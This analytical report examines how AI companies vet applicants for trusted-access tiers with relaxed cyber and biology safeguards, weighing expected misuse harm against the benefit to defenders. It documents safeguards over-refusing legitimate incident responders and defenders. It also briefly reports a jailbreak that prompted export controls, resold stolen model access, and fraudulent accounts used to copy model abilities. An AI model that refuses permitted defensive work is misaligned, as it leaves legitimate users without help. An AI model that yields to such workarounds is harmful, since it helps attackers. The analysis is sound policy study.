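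Anterola and colleagues do not think the evidence supports a number for biology. For cyber, they set a ceiling on harm instead of comparing harm with benefit. Under their central assumptions, a trusted tier would have to cut exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep expected yearly harm below $1 billion. They present this as an illustrative target for auditors, since the estimate of global cybercrime losses behind it could be several times too high or too low. The target covers vetting, monitoring, resistance to jailbreaks and account security together, so it is not a value for *q*. Their model also sets the benefit to defenders at zero, so it can be used to estimate how much exposure a company would need to remove, but not how many defenders would be worth refusing to achieve that.

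The rule can also justify blocking nearly everyone for a time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, the weaker Opus 5 still answered them, so *B* was only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference might be tiny for a student and large for a drug designer. Anthropic also said the block let it release the model to users in other fields, and their benefit should be counted if the model would otherwise have been held back. The block still hindered biologists, however. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) reported that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

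### Applicants react to the rules

The example fixes the number of malicious applicants at 10, but the company's choices affect how many apply. People blocked by the default safeguards have a reason to seek a tier with relaxed ones, and Anthropic has said Mythos 5's cyber abilities make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors." As companies narrow their classifiers, fewer honest users need to apply, so attackers may make up a larger share of applicants.

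A small increase in the number of malicious applicants can make refusing everyone cheaper than vetting. If 50 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious instead of 10, and each one admitted cost $10 million, vetting would admit 10 of them and cost about $105 million in total. Refusing everyone would cost $99.5 million.

If the odds of malice in the applicant pool rise fivefold, the odds that an applicant with the same evidence is malicious also rise fivefold. Elkan's proof of this assumes that only the number of malicious applicants has changed, not the evidence they present. If a more powerful tier attracts better-prepared attackers, their evidence will also look more convincing, and a fivefold correction will be too small.

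Strict vetting can work in the other direction by discouraging attackers from applying, which saves *H* without a reviewer having to catch anyone, but it also deters some honest people. Suppose an ID rule halves the number of malicious applicants in the $10 million example and deters 10% of the legitimate ones. The total cost falls only slightly, from about $25 million to $24.5 million. Counting the program's rejections would not reveal the benefit, because the deterred attackers never applied.

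Airport officials try to increase deterrence by making screening partly random. A passenger with a good score is more likely to get quick screening but can never count on it, which makes the system harder to exploit. Scurich and colleagues calculate that at a d′ of 2, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubles the expected cost of errors, and that the proportional increase is larger when the evidence is better.

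Randomness might deter fewer people from an AI tier, because a refused applicant can often try again. If each attempt gave a malicious applicant an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would give a 67% chance. Reviewers who keep track of earlier applications can lower that figure, so *q* should count the people who eventually get in rather than the applications approved.

### H and B differ between applicants

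No single threshold is exactly right for every applicant, because the threshold depends on how much the applicant would gain from the tier. If *H* stays at $10 million and the tier is worth $1 million to a team that protects a network of hospitals, the threshold for that team is about 9%. For a hobbyist who would gain $100, it is about one in 100,000. A provider with the same doubts about both applicants' identities could therefore be justified in admitting the hospital team and refusing the hobbyist, even if both are equally likely to be honest.

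In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the full amount. It earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves, loses $20 of goodwill if it refuses one, and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one, since that may prevent further crime. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

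An AI company could similarly vary its threshold with the task. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes research on finer tiers based on how likely a dual-use request is to come from someone malicious (*p*) and how much damage could follow (*H*). A program that considers only these two factors would treat the hospital team and the hobbyist alike.

Both *H* and *B* also change over time, because refused applicants may find another model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for moving quickly because defenders have a limited period before advanced attack tools become widely available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines whom a restriction delays during that period. In Commey's model, attackers and defenders each find a substitute at some average rate, and access adds nothing for people who already have one. With Commey's illustrative rates, a sophisticated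 attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and a defender about 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of such attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack one, so *H* would have fallen faster than *B* and the threshold should rise.

That argument applies to skilled attackers with money or state support. Commey points out that opportunistic attackers usually have fewer alternatives. For them, the tier could add nearly as much harm as if no alternatives existed. If defenders find substitutes while those attackers do not, *B* falls faster than *H* and the company should become stricter. The right adjustment depends on which kinds of attackers apply for access.

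### Averages and extreme harms

*H* is an average, so its value may not show that a very rare disaster is possible. Suppose the worst outcome in biology is a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. If a malicious user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, *H* is $10 million, and vetting is the best policy in the example. If the chance is one in a thousand, *H* is $10 billion, and refusing everyone is better than the same vetting.

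A company could hardly tell these two cases apart from experience. The program admits two malicious applicants per pool, so even if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic, there is a 99.8% chance that neither does. The company could run the tier for years without a disaster and still have a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Some people would also reject the averaging itself. A society might give up more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe from which it could not recover, just as a household pays more for fire insurance than its average fire damage. The rule can include this by giving *H* a higher value, but the increase is a choice about how cautious to be rather than a measurement. Commey likewise treats the social value of catastrophic outcomes as an input to the model rather than trying to derive it.

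### Why a company may choose differently from society

So far *H* and *B* have covered harm and benefit to everyone. A company receives only part of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. If it keeps a share *a* of *B* and bears a share *c* of *H*, its own threshold is

*aB ÷ (aB + cH)*

The company will be stricter than society would want when *c* is larger than *a*, and more lenient when *c* is smaller.

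Suppose the company in the $10 million example earns $200 from each legitimate user and would lose $2 million in lawsuits and lost business from each misuse. Its threshold is then about one in 10,000, while society's is about one in 1,000. It would refuse an applicant with a one-in-5,000 chance of being malicious, although society would gain from admitting that person.

The shares may well be this uneven in cybersecurity. When an attacker uses a company's model, the press can name the company and officials can punish it. But nobody knows which vulnerability a refused defender would have found, so a hospital that criminals later break into has no reason to connect the attack with a rejected application.

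The trouble over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much harm a visible failure can do. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak prompted US export controls. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the sudden shutdown of a model meant to help with advanced security work. A publicised false admission could have similar consequences. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users bear most of the burden of those false flags.

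Users who can complain in public have more influence. That same month, after AI researchers objected to hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). A small charity that never applies for a tier because it can't meet the rules has no comparable way to make its loss known.

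Commey identifies another reason companies may restrict access too much. Controlled access protects a company's subscription income, its usage data and its control over products built on the model, even if it does nothing for security. But a company can also have an incentive to release a model widely, to win customers or weaken a rival, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

The danger of leniency grows with the size of the harm, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that misuse would do $10 billion of damage but the company would bear only $10 million of it, and that the company still earns $200 from each legitimate user. It would admit applicants with up to about a one in 50,000 chance of misuse, 20 times the one in a million that society would accept. The same company could therefore be too strict about ordinary cyber work and too lenient about biology.

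Companies also disagree with one another. In April 2026, OpenAI was opening its cyber program to vetted agencies at every level of government, while Anthropic was limiting an early Mythos model to the members of Project Glasswing. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that help with cyber defence should not be reserved for the largest companies (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Anthropic argued that a slower approach was needed to restrain an arms race with hackers. The two companies may have had different estimates of *H*, *B* or the base rate, or expected to bear different shares of the cost, but we can't tell which from their choices alone.

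## What does it cost to admit a malicious applicant?

In the worked example, each malicious user caused a fixed added harm, *H*, of $10 million or $10 billion. Nobody knows the true figure for any real tier. To estimate it, a company has to consider who might get in and what the tier would let them do that they could not do without it.

### Four routes into a tier

A malicious person can gain access to a tier by posing as someone else, by applying through a front organisation, by applying under their own name as a genuine professional, or by using an honest member's stolen account. Vetting works best against impostors and can do almost nothing about stolen accounts, because their owners were rightly admitted.

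Light checks let in many impostors. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. They used more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). The operators allegedly wanted to copy the model's abilities, not to hack anyone, but the case shows roughly how many accounts an organised group can open. A tier that requires a government ID and a live selfie is much harder to enter in bulk, since every account needs its own document and face. These checks are less effective against a single patient applicant with a convincing false identity.

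A front organisation is a registered company, so it will pass a check that the business exists. A reviewer also has to look at its owners, customers and record of work. Anthropic asks smaller testing firms for some of this information when they apply for Red Team Access, which makes a front slower and more expensive to build. A search of public sources found no confirmed case of a front joining an AI tier.

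Companies that hide nothing may be harder to vet. Anthropic caught commercial spyware vendors, among other groups, misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a firm may have a registered office, skilled staff and paying clients. A reviewer who confirms all of that still has to decide whether those clients should benefit from the tier.

A genuine professional who means harm presents the same evidence as an honest colleague, and all of it is true. Vetting can catch this person only if something in their past gives them away and the reviewer looks for it.

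Any estimate of the tier's total harm should include harm done through stolen accounts, even though these are not false admissions. Admitting someone who knowingly sells access does count as a false admission.

Google's threat researchers found services that collect stolen AI access and resell it to subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Anthropic requires vetted organisations to replace their keys every seven days, which would have been far too late to prevent those charges. Other thieves took active access tokens, which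 work without a password or a second proof of identity, so strong login rules don't fully prevent misuse either.

The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reported that another service, Poison Claude, had 872 active users when researchers at the identity company Okta examined it. It charged them 5 to 15% of the official price and passed their requests through a pool of accounts opened to collect free credits. Poison Claude advertised general models such as Opus 4.8, presumably with the default safeguards on. The same customers would probably pay more for an account with relaxed safeguards, and one such account could serve many of them. *H* for a single admitted reseller might therefore be the combined harm done by hundreds of unvetted people.

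The closest public case to a break-in at a restricted AI program happened in April 2026. A handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had reserved for Project Glasswing, on the day of its announcement. One member's job at a contractor helped them get in, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The users told Bloomberg that they were trying out unreleased models and not running hacking prompts, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Through Vendor System*. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have stopped them, because they got in through a supplier.

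### Professionals who turned to crime

Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin worked for companies that help victims of ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In 2023 they and a third man, Angelo Martino, carried out ransomware attacks themselves. They used a strain called BlackCat and promised its administrators 20% of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They took about $1.2 million from one victim and caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office. In spring 2026 a federal judge in Florida sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each.

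Goldberg and Martin had good credentials and did the kind of work Defense Access is meant for. Goldberg worked for the incident response firm Sygnia, and Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*.

Martino was also a negotiator. He sold the confidential bargaining positions of five of his employer's clients to the gang that was extorting them, and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026. Law enforcement has seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Martino's employer hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. An AI company that let this employer choose its own users would have relied on a firm that employed two of the three attackers.

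Peter Williams had an even stronger record. According to Lawfare, he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and rose to become general manager of Trenchant, the part of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them under written contracts to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. That figure does not cover any damage the broker's customers did with the tools.

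The best-known case in biology remains disputed. In 2010 the Justice Department announced the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors filed charges, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies committee later found that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. According to the Justice Department, the FBI replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, including traditional police work that the committee had not reviewed.

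If the FBI is right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, better vetting might have kept him away from anthrax. According to CBS News, an expert panel found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and that background investigators could have seen the records both before and after the attacks. The investigators never followed up a name that Ivins had given on disclosure forms. In *The Uncleared Lab*, aghuff doubts that Ivins was involved at all, but treats the official finding as a reason to evaluate people throughout their careers rather than rely on one check at entry.

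Court records list only people investigators caught, so these cases cannot give a base rate. aghuff admits not knowing the rate of malicious insiders in biology "because the sample is mercifully small."

We also learn little about *H* from the cases. Goldberg, Martin and Martino already had the skills and got the ransomware from its makers in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Martino didn't need to hack anything to betray his clients, and Ivins already worked with anthrax. The harm was serious in each case, but an AI model with relaxed safeguards might have added almost nothing to it.

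### Misuse inside the AI programs

A search of public sources found no documented case of a vetted member misusing an AI trusted-access tier.

That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but only one involving the Fable or Mythos lines, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. However, Anthropic's cyber program at the time relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, and the report's overview does not separate vetted accounts from ordinary ones. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable or new, so they are not a full count. Misuse may also take time to detect, since OpenAI's cyber program is less than a year old and Williams stole from his employer for three years.

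### Added harm and total harm

Researchers who study AI misuse call added harm "marginal risk". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that estimates of it can mislead because people often cannot agree on what the attacker would have had otherwise. For a single kind of attack, the calculation is

*H = damage per success × (successes with the tier − successes with the best alternative)*

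Suppose a ransomware crew could break into eight companies a year with tools anyone can get and ten with the tier, and each break-in does $1.2 million of damage. With the tier, the crew does $12 million of damage a year, but *H* is only the $2.4 million from the two extra victims. An AI company that used the total for *H* would set its admission threshold about five times too low and turn away defenders it should admit.

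The tier may also make attacks faster or larger without making any single one more likely to succeed. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth to judge how much AI helped an attacker. It thinks the danger is greater across the whole course of an attack than in writing exploits alone. If so, a tier that mainly lifts blocks on exploits and vulnerabilities unlocks only part of the help AI can give an attacker, and the rest may already be available to anyone.

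### What Anthropic's test measured

The most direct public evidence on what a tier adds comes from CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for each level of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives these results:

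| Access | Trials that met a block | Trials the model completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetted access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), which is effectively the same as 34 out of 50. Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. That seems fair for Defense Access, where a malicious member would have met a block in 92% of trials. Under Red Team Access, the classifiers did not slow the model on these challenges. They still block acts such as deploying ransomware, but for much of the work in between, Anthropic depends on having admitted the right people and on monitoring them afterwards.

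With only fifty trials, the true success rate under Defense Access could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 19%, even if the trials were independent. They were not fully independent, because the model attempted each challenge five times, and the four successes may have come from one or two easy challenges.

Benchmark scores can overstate the danger of a real attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs similar tests on simulated networks and acknowledges that they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. Completing a simulated break-in also doesn't involve choosing a victim, negotiating a ransom or laundering the money. The BlackCat attackers had to do all three and still went to prison.

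CyScenarioBench can also understate the danger, because it measures only what the model achieves by itself. A trial blocked at its fifth stage has already given the user four stages of help, and a skilled person might finish the job by hand or with another model. Goldberg and Williams would have brought years of experience to the work.

The table also compares the tier with the same model under default safeguards, but *H* requires a comparison with what an attacker could do using other tools if Claude refused. Suppose a freely available model completed 20 of the same 50 trials. Red Team Access would then add 14 successes, not 34. Defense Access would add none on this kind of task, because the attacker would do better with the free model.

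### What an attacker could use instead

The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot monitor or withdraw private copies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber ability. Three months earlier, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

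AISI's figures come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a single flaw, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it on par with a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

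Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

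In some cases, these models can already develop exploits, a use that Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use autonomous hacking tools. The attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes how the tools looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, so the attackers did not need new vulnerabilities.

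### Is the added harm in cybersecurity small or large?

This evidence can support a good case that *H* is small. Most attackers want money and will take the easiest victim, and for that a free model and a list of bad passwords are enough. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which summarises the NCSC's annual report. Joining a vetted tier also means handing over a passport and letting the company keep your data, neither of which is needed to use a downloaded model. An attacker with a choice should therefore prefer the download, and any harm they do with it isn't added by the vetted tier.

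*H* could be large because a tier keeps receiving new models, so a malicious member stays about six months ahead of people using open models for as long as the access lasts. Capabilities can also jump within six months. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. Lawfare argues that open models are already extremely useful for attacks and that "the genie is out of the bottle." But the evaluation it cites found the open model Kimi 2.5 weaker than closed models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is the work people need a tier for.

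Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. An outsider without the same access to the code would find fewer, but might need only one unpatched vulnerability for an attack. Williams took three years to steal eight components. A person in his position who had a current model with no blocks on exploit development might be able to develop exploits instead of stealing them.

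A single successful attack can also be very expensive. A 2025 cyberattack directly cost Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, more than $260 million, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If a tier raised one malicious member's chance of causing such a loss by one percentage point, *H* would be $2.6 million, and the invented vetting program described earlier would still be worth running. At 20 points, *H* would be $52 million, and the company would do better to close the program.

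The evidence suggests that *H* is small for opportunistic criminals, particularly under Defense Access. It is much less reassuring about skilled professionals with Red Team Access to the latest model, for whom the remaining gap in exploit development could matter a great deal. These professionals also have the most convincing credentials, so a company that calculates *H* from the average cybercriminal will underestimate it for the malicious applicants most likely to pass its strictest checks.

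### Why biology is different

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant. Much of the damage can be repaired, and defenders can usually patch the flaw, restore the files and learn from the incident before the next one. An FBI tool that unlocked files encrypted by BlackCat let victims avoid about $99 million in ransom payments. But some harm is permanent, such as the leak of a patient's records, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

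Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that one disputed case, the 2001 anthrax attack, still dominates the American discussion. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, which limited the number of deaths. A pathogen that did spread could not be recalled, and the deaths it caused could not be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

Open-weight models limit added harm in biology too. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to Zhang, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Much of the advice that a biology tier protects may therefore be available elsewhere. That comparison is more than a year old, though, and answering questions about laboratory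 work is different from doing it. Better advice may help an attacker very little if they also lack materials or laboratory skill, but it could help a great deal if advice is all they lack.

Even a good substitute may not change which policy is best. Take the earlier example of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, and suppose that an attacker using open models already has 90% of the chance of causing it that they would have with the tier. If the chance with the tier is one in a million, substitution cuts *H* from $10 million to $1 million, and vetting remains the best policy in the example. If the chance is one in a thousand, *H* falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, and refusing everyone remains better. The tenfold reduction changes neither decision, because the attacker's chance of success is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

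## What does it cost to refuse a legitimate defender or scientist?

The worked example put the tier's added benefit, *B*, at $10,000 for each legitimate user. That figure was invented, like the figures for *H*, and it is harder to check because a refusal has no identifiable victim who can add up the damage. A refused defender may find a flaw months late or never, and a refused scientist may spend weeks on a problem that a better model could have solved in a day. Applicants and reviewers also spend time on the process, some people never apply, and others turn to models that nobody monitors.

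### A defender blocked during an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system had entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The responders wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

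Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Hugging Face had applied for a tier, so this was a failure of the default safeguards rather than a wrongful refusal. But a defender whom a program had refused would meet the same blocks. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program after the incident. Applying during the attack might not have helped, because even a two-day review, Anthropic's target for Defense Access, would have taken about as long as the weekend in which the intruder spread. A security team may get much of a tier's value during a few days like these, and it needs approval before it knows when they will come.

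Hugging Face probably lost little, because GLM-5.2 completed the work and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. *B* was the time wasted on the blocked requests, plus any benefit a stronger model would have added. A hospital without the staff or hardware to run a large model at short notice would have lost much more.

Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. That can be a sensible choice for an honest user, but AI companies can't monitor what happens on those machines. If honest users leave faster than attackers do, the share of attackers among the remaining applicants also rises.

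### What Glasswing's members found

The largest published figures on what admitted users achieve come from Project Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, CNA reported. More than 33,000 of the combined findings have so far been rated critical or high severity.

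Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes decades-old software flaws that people found using an AI model. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. We don't know how much longer either flaw would have lasted if the people who found them had been refused access to the model.

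Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied the partners' figures. That works out at about 3,900 vulnerabilities each. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners and invited about 150 more in June, so for that estimate to hold, the members who didn't report would need to have found around 3,100 each. They may have, but organisations that found many vulnerabilities were perhaps more likely to report, and those that joined in June had less time to look.

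We can't assume that each refused applicant would have found 3,900 vulnerabilities. Anthropic picked its partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have enormous amounts of code and many engineers to search it, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project.

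A company that admits its most valuable applicants first should expect the next one to add less. That applicant might be a two-person security testing firm with a few small clients. Several people may also find the same software flaw, in which case refusing one of them loses nothing. But the next applicant could be the only maintainer of a small program that thousands of companies rely on, so a low average value among the remaining applicants would not justify refusing them all.

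The 129,000 should also be compared with what the partners would have found anyway. Mozilla's results give a rough idea of the difference. Its Firefox team identified 271 vulnerabilities in one release with Mythos Preview, while earlier work with the weaker Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. This twelvefold difference suggests that a better model helps a great deal, although Mozilla searched different versions of the browser and may have searched harder the second time. An applicant refused today would usually lose less than this, because the default safeguards on Fable 5.1 still allow searches for vulnerabilities.

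### What is a flaw worth if nobody fixes it?

Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Punto Informatico reported that by October, Glasswing had led to just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the number of vulnerabilities found. That share should grow, since many of the findings were recent, and one patch can fix several flaws. But Anthropic had written in May that progress depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch what the models found. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that outside experts still saw repair as the bottleneck in October.

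*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure. Of 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 as the result of the whole project, but VulnCheck counted Anthropic's own findings, not the flaws that partners found and repaired in their own products.

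How much a refusal matters depends largely on who owns the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws in its own browser. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each report they receive from strangers, and false reports take time they could have spent on real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. By May, other maintainers had asked for slower disclosure, and 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had disclosed had been patched, according to Techzine.

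For a defender who looks for vulnerabilities, the added benefit is roughly

*B = extra flaws found × share fixed × chance that an attacker would have used each one × damage per attack*

VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them, or just under 0.5%. This rate is a poor guide to what attackers would have done without the discoveries, since some of the flaws might have stayed hidden and patches may have prevented attacks on others. Still, suppose that a flaw has a 0.5% chance of being attacked if the applicant doesn't find it, and that each attack would do $1.2 million of damage, the sum one BlackCat victim paid. Suppose also that the applicant would find 100 flaws with the tier and 80 without it.

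If owners fix 7% of the extra 20 flaws, *B* is $8,400, close to the figure in the worked example. It rises to $120,000 if the applicant owns the code and fixes all 20. With *H* at $10 million, that increase would raise the admission threshold from about one in 1,200 to about one in 84. A reviewer might therefore learn more about *B* by asking who will repair the flaws than by asking how many the applicant expects to find.

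### Delay, paperwork and people who never apply

Vetting also takes up the time of the people it admits. If each legitimate applicant in the example spent five hours collecting documents, and an hour of their time was worth $100, the total cost would be about $5 million, the same as for the 500 wrongful refusals. This doesn't include the reviewers' time.

The cost of waiting for a review depends on how soon the user needs access. If a tier is worth $10,000 a year to a user and the benefit is spread evenly over the year, a two-week review costs that user a little under $400. A penetration tester whose contract starts on Monday could lose the whole job because of the same delay.

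People who never apply may lose more in total than people who are refused. Some don't want to submit a passport or let an AI company keep their data, and others read the rules and assume they will fail. In the earlier example, an ID rule deterred 10% of legitimate applicants. About 1,000 people stayed away and together lost $10 million, roughly twice as much as those the program refused.

The real number could be far larger. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If 100,000 of them went without a tier worth $10,000 to each, the loss would be $1 billion. No one has published a count of the legitimate users who are going without, though press reports suggest that the problem is common. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal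 rates across the leading models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* adds that the limits hinder legitimate research on attack techniques despite the companies' vetted programs.

### Eligible people turned away

In mid-2026, Anthropic told applicants in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered them an appeal form, but it gave no error rate. If "occasionally" meant 1% of the legitimate applicants in the worked example, the refusals would cost about $1 million, and if it meant 10%, about $10 million.

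OpenAI's clearest public failure came in August 2026, when a verification fault removed some individual members' access to Daybreak Blue. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes losing access without an email or a warning after more than a month of approved use. Support staff told the user to reapply, but the account was ineligible under the new check, and support could not restore the earlier approval.

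Two other users described the same loss of access. One had been using the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and got an error message even when opening old chats. The other turned on extra security, verified again and exchanged more than 20 messages with support, but never learned why the access was lost.

These reports come from the users themselves, and a malicious user could post the same complaint. OpenAI may also have concluded that, under its rules, its system should never have approved some of these users. Even then, any of them who was doing honest work counts as a false exclusion.

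Losing access can do more harm than being refused at the start, because by then a member may have dropped their old tools, promised work to clients and stored months of notes in a system they can no longer open. A company that counts only refused applications will miss this harm. Members who have seen others lose access also have a reason not to depend on the tier.

### When nationality was the test

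Export controls issued on June 12, 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

Fortune (2026) reported that the government acted over fears that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

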